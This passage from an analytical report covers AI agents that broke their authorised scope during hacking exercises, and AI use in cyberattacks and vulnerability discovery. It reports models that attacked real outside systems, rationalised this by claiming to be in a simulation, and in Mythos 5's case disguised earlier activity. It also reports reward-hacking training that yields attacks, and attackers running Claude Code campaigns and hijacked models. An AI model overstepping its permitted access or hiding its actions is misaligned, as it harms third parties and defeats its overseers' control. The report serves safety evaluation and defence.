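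Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. The two figures measure different things, because most of Anthropic's runs probably ended without the agent both getting stuck and finding an open connection, while AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard exercise. A low overall rate can therefore hide a high rate in the few runs where an agent has both a reason and an opportunity to overstep.

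### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models' beliefs about the simulation were false but arguably reasonable, since Anthropic had told them there was no internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It now says the models tend to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and are willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also regrets relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

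The strongest evidence for this change came from Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise the real internet, but mostly failed to once it had a plan that depended on being in a simulation.

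The researchers also replayed parts of the run after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that they might be real, but it attacked about as often as before. It gave up its planned route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the connection led to a live system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

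The research model's decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Anthropic stresses that all four models were pursuing their assigned task and that none tried to hide what it had done. AISI's incident is worse in that respect because Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity.

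The public versions of these models have classifiers that would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but mainly because they block this kind of exercise in general. The instructions triggered them before the agent had done anything, and they would have stopped an authorised test just as quickly. The vetted testers who most often set such tasks work without these classifiers.

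### What makes agents overstep

In nearly all of these cases, the agent had run out of permitted ways to finish its task. The Opus 4.6 model made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The research model's target had shut down on schedule. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. When the replays started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. A way to end the task seems to work best if the agent has it before it starts looking for alternatives.

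Difficulty can't be the only reason agents overstep. AISI had accidentally led some of its agents to believe that their exercise had no permitted solution, but others overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. Models also respond differently to the pressure of an impossible task. On the same nearly impossible tasks, Sol attacked the bait more than half the time and Astra never did.

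Part of that difference probably comes from training. An agent rewarded for completing tasks sometimes earns the reward in a way its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do more of this, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models Anthropic tried ever did.

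That experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce an agent that attacks outsiders, but not that this happened to Mythos 5. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training and couldn't identify a single cause. A classifier flagged 2% to 4% of training episodes for mild versions of the same self-serving reasoning. If the rewards were teaching this reasoning, the rate should have risen during training, but it didn't. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. Most of these were computer-use tasks, and flaws in some of them made the intended solution unavailable. This is suggestive because it is close to the situation Mythos 5 met in the incident, but these episodes were a tiny share of its training.

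False beliefs about being in a simulation explain less of the models' behaviour than they first seemed to. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and the Opus 4.6 model never described its surroundings as simulated. Both assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. Belief mattered more for the research model, which backed off in every replay where the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. With Mythos 5, the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause, because the model's behaviour hardly changed when the evidence changed.

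Unclear scope has the best experimental support, because researchers changed the instructions and watched the behaviour change.

| Model | What researchers changed | Share of runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | 52% |
| | Stated that anything unlisted was out of scope | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| | Added a notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
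| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | 100% |
| | Added a reminder of the scope three turns earlier | 60% |
| | Added the same reminder just before the action | 10% |

Only the changes within each model are meaningful. The rates can't be compared between models, because each comes from a different situation and Anthropic replayed its runs from points just before a harmful action. Opus 4.7's behavior depended far more on whether it had permission than on whether the system was real. After the notice on the company's system, most of its remaining activity was only reading, such as browsing public pages.

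Anthropic suggested in July that its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in and out of scope. AISI's experience shows that the explanation has to be complete, because its agents went outside the permitted networks even though it had listed those networks and some forbidden systems. Testers would do better to say that everything unlisted is forbidden, including people and services on the internet.

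Even a complete instruction can become less effective as the model keeps working. The same reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the conversation, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The exercises in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. In a job that long, a scope statement given at the start is a weak safeguard, even if it is included in every summary of the conversation. Repeating it automatically before each risky action should work better.

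Impossible tasks and incomplete instructions seem to give models the opportunity to exceed their limits, while training affects how often they do so. The tasks and instructions are much easier to fix than the training, since any tester can give the model a way to give up on a task and can define the scope more strictly.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

Anthropic built simulations to compare its models. One set reproduced the hacking exercises, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set used ordinary programming and data work that the agent couldn't complete without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

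| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox's edge in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was far worse than any other model in the hacking exercises. The two newer models did no better in those exercises than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and perhaps slightly worse. The sandbox results improved much more steadily. Newer Claude models therefore seem more reliable in ordinary technical work, but there is little sign of progress in the setting where the real incidents happened.

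These rates are useful only for rough comparisons. The model that ran each simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates should be higher than in normal use. Anthropic also doubts that they rank its models precisely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

OpenAI's record is uneven too. It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release after its own safety tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users accurately what it had done. It is reassuring that the tests caught this, but a later version of a model evidently doesn't always keep to its limits better than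 an earlier one.

A fair comparison would give old and new models the same tasks, written by an outside body after all the models had finished training. Each task would come in four versions, with or without a permitted solution and with complete or vague limits. This would show how much each condition affects whether models stay within the limits, and whether newer models do better in all four versions. The testers would count the first step outside the limits, so that a more skilful model wouldn't look worse just for getting further. They would also need practice systems convincing enough that models rarely question whether they are real, which nobody has yet built. Half the runs could include an approved way to give up.

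The number of runs needed would depend on how rare the behaviour is. A few dozen per model would be enough to tell a rate of 82% from one of 31%. Telling 2% from 1% reliably would take about 2,300 runs of each model.

Outsiders also need access to what happens inside the companies. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. The same kind of access to a random sample of customers' security jobs, with the customers' consent, would show how often agents face these temptations in real work. That number matters as much as any test score, because the expected number of successful attacks on outsiders is:

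N × c × r × s

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of jobs agents run, multiplied by the share in which an agent gets stuck and could get past the obstacle by breaking its limits, the rate at which it then does so, and the chance that the resulting attack works. No test so far has measured how often agents get stuck in this way. Suppose that a company's customers run a million jobs, that this happens in one job in 10,000, that the agent then oversteps 30% of the time, and that a tenth of its attacks succeed. That makes three successful attacks. If the next model oversteps half as often but its attacks succeed three times as often, the number rises to 4.5.

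## What attackers and defenders have done with models outside tests

A model that scores well on hacking tests causes harm only if someone attacks with it and the attack does damage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a test score therefore doesn't measure risk. It shows what could go wrong, but gives only partial evidence of how often it will happen and none of how bad it would be.

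In their view, attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100 neutrally phrased requests for the kind of small technical job that attackers need done. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers only sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

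Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people, has been cited as a threat that looked worse in theory than in practice. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from late 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another count of phishing fell sharply in March 2023, after a supplier of free web addresses shut down. The supply of web addresses, rather than the ability to write good emails, may have been what limited scammers.

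The chat models in the study only answered individual requests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected the risk to rise considerably if attackers could automate whole stages of an attack, and within a year one group of attackers had done so.

### A campaign run mostly by Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. It banned the accounts over the ten days after detection and notified affected organisations.

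Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The attackers had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, which it could not check.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

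Outsiders can't verify much of this account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks. The company also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude for cyber defence and its report recommends that security teams use AI. But publishing the report also meant admitting that its own safeguards had let the campaign start.

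The 80% to 90% figure measures the amount of work and doesn't account for its difficulty. Humans chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents, which may have been the hardest parts. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. Claude's main contribution was probably speed and scale, and nobody knows how many of the same organisations the group would have breached without it.

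### What the 2026 threat reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*, attackers broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. They also obtained login tokens for more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work, which took about 34 hours. A separate group linked to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies.

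The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* explains that in most of the report's cyber cases, agents carried out parts of the attack themselves, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Work was divided the same way in GTG-1002, but this approach is no longer limited to one well-resourced group. The cases show that some less experienced people can now run attacks that used to take a team. CyberScoop goes further and summarises Anthropic's findings as showing that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, which is a very broad conclusion to draw from selected cases.

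Anthropic also thinks commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits relative to the help AI gives at every other stage of an attack. If so, exploit benchmarks measure only a small part of the danger, and tests on whole networks are more informative.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, none of the report's cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This may mean the classifiers and access checks worked. But Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two months when the report's period ended, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

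Google described a case from spring 2026 in which an attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. However, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

By 16 November Google had found something closer to a fully autonomous attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program called exploit_agent, which researchers found on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims. The program studied newly released fixes to identify the flaws they closed, then wrote and ran exploits, with no human involvement in those stages. Its operator seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education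 websites. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google still distinguishes this from an attack that is autonomous from start to finish.

NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the new attack tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces. This fits Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly any better at evading detection.

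NTN24 also gives Google's figures for the whole field. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day cases rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. That jump is larger than chance would usually produce, but one group using several flaws could account for much of it. The totals don't show how many attackers used AI.

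### Attacks run on other people's models

Some criminals avoid the developers' controls by taking over other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that researchers at the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. The tool sent the decoy instructions meant for a real model, which was to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval.

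The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside, most of them from people or programs looking for models to use. It never carried out the instructions, so the requests are evidence only of what the criminals wanted to do. Google's investigators have dealt with real cases, some of which cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total.

An attacker who hijacks a customer's account gets computing that someone else pays for. Google considers computing one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI. The developer also can't ban the attacker, because the requests come from the customer's account. Hijacking weakens account checks too, because a criminal who takes over an approved account can do whatever that customer is allowed to do.

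### What developers can't see

A developer sees only the misuse of its own models, and only the part that it detects. Let A be the number of AI-assisted attacks in a period, h the share that use a particular developer's hosted models, and d the share of those that the developer detects. Then:

Cases the developer finds = A × h × d

If there are 1,000 attacks, 40% of them use one developer's models, and the developer detects 5% of those, it finds 20 cases. If it starts detecting 10%, it finds 40, even though attackers are doing the same things as before. A rise in detected cases therefore doesn't prove that misuse is rising, and a fall may mean only that attackers have moved to downloadable or hijacked models.

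Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. A broader Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* notes that the study included only bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Google also investigates break-ins at victims' networks, so it can find attacks that used other companies' models. But it found exploit_agent because someone had left a server exposed, and more careful operators are harder to find.

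*'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. The alliance was forecasting something different from the attacks described above, most of which used general-purpose models directed by other software. Attackers seem to have managed without specialised models so far, which is not reassuring.

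### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The largest published defensive effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

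CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. That estimate is uncertain because the organisations that replied may have been the ones with the most to report.

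Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches, about 7% of the number of flaws found. The share of flaws fixed may be higher, because one patch can close several.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of running totals from its scans of open-source projects, which show where backlogs form. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the earlier figures.

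| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched almost tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some reports are wrong.

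VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and compares this with the 37,966 possible flaws. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But Garrity is right that the ledger's 217 doesn't match the dashboard's 629. The security expert Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was withholding details.

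Garrity also doubts that the flaws matter much to attackers. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may have been of little use, or defenders may have fixed them in time. The count also leaves out the thousands of flaws that remain private.

### Why fixes lag behind discoveries

Before reporting a serious flaw, Anthropic usually has outside security firms reproduce it and judge its severity. The firms had reviewed 6,376 flaws by November and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more and partly because others had already reported some of them. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this review. That left about 28,000 possible flaws that nobody had independently reviewed or reported.

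The 94% includes real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as faults in code that outsiders can't normally reach. Garrity reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings as serious. Maintainers who trusted the model's ratings would have far too many urgent reports to deal with.

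In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its findings straight to maintainers who sign up. This avoids the queue for outside review but gives maintainers more to check. VulnCheck found 34 published reports for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor ones, and it had yet to decide on the other 9. Curl has already had a lot of scrutiny, so other projects may get better results.

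Fixes come faster when the people who find the flaws can also change the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But the Glasswing partners also own much of their code, and the low count of released patches suggests that owning the code isn't enough on its own to prevent delays.

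In May, when a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. But from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and others after 45 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the company is shortening the deadlines because different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for months. Maintainers can get more time for fixes that are hard to deploy.

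The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the flaw anyway. If they aren't, and the maintainer misses the deadline, publication reveals a flaw they might never have found. The ledger offers some support for Anthropic, since the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. But it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers had found.

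Anthropic's count of patched flaws also doesn't show how many users have installed the patches, and the delay before installation may be the most dangerous one. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly use known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale. Tools such as exploit_agent also use the fixes as a guide, so each patch helps attackers target users who are slow to install it.

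### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could update. In response, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

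Five days later, the feared wave of attacks had not appeared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The precautions may be why so little happened.

After the fixes came out, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. NTN24 reports that people had probably generated them with language models. They slowed down the defenders, who had to test or dismiss them while also looking for signs of real attacks.

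### Data that would show which side gains more

Counts of flaws found and misuse cases detected can both rise without showing whether people are safer. A better measure would be how long machines stay open to attack after a working exploit exists. For each flaw, let m be the average number of unpatched machines during that time and t its length in days. Adding up all the flaws gives:

Total exposure = sum of (m × t)

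Suppose that users take 20 days to install a patch, and attackers used to need 30 days after its release to write an exploit, so every machine was patched in time. If AI cuts the attackers' 30 days to one, some machines are exposed for 19 days. Installing the patch faster would shorten that exposure, but writing it faster wouldn't, because the attackers start when it is released.

Software makers could estimate m from automatic update records, and security companies could record when they first see each exploit. Both would have to publish the data for a random sample of flaws, because famous ones get unusually quick attention. To measure damage as well as exposure, investigators would need to examine a random sample of break-ins, look for evidence of AI use, and compare the losses and time taken in the AI-assisted break-ins with those in the others. Insurers could help, because they see attacks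 regardless of which company's model the criminals used.

It would also help to know how many flaws are left. If two teams search the same program independently, one finding a flaws and the other b, with c in common, a rough estimate of the total is:

Total flaws = (a × b) / c

If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program has about 200, and fixing everything they found would remove three quarters of them. If only two are the same, the program has about 5,000, and fixing everything they found would leave an attacker almost as many to choose from. This estimate is too low when both teams find the same easy flaws, as two similar models probably would. Developers could reduce this error by comparing the flaws found by different models and by human experts, and by checking whether the flaws that attackers later exploit were already on the defenders' lists.
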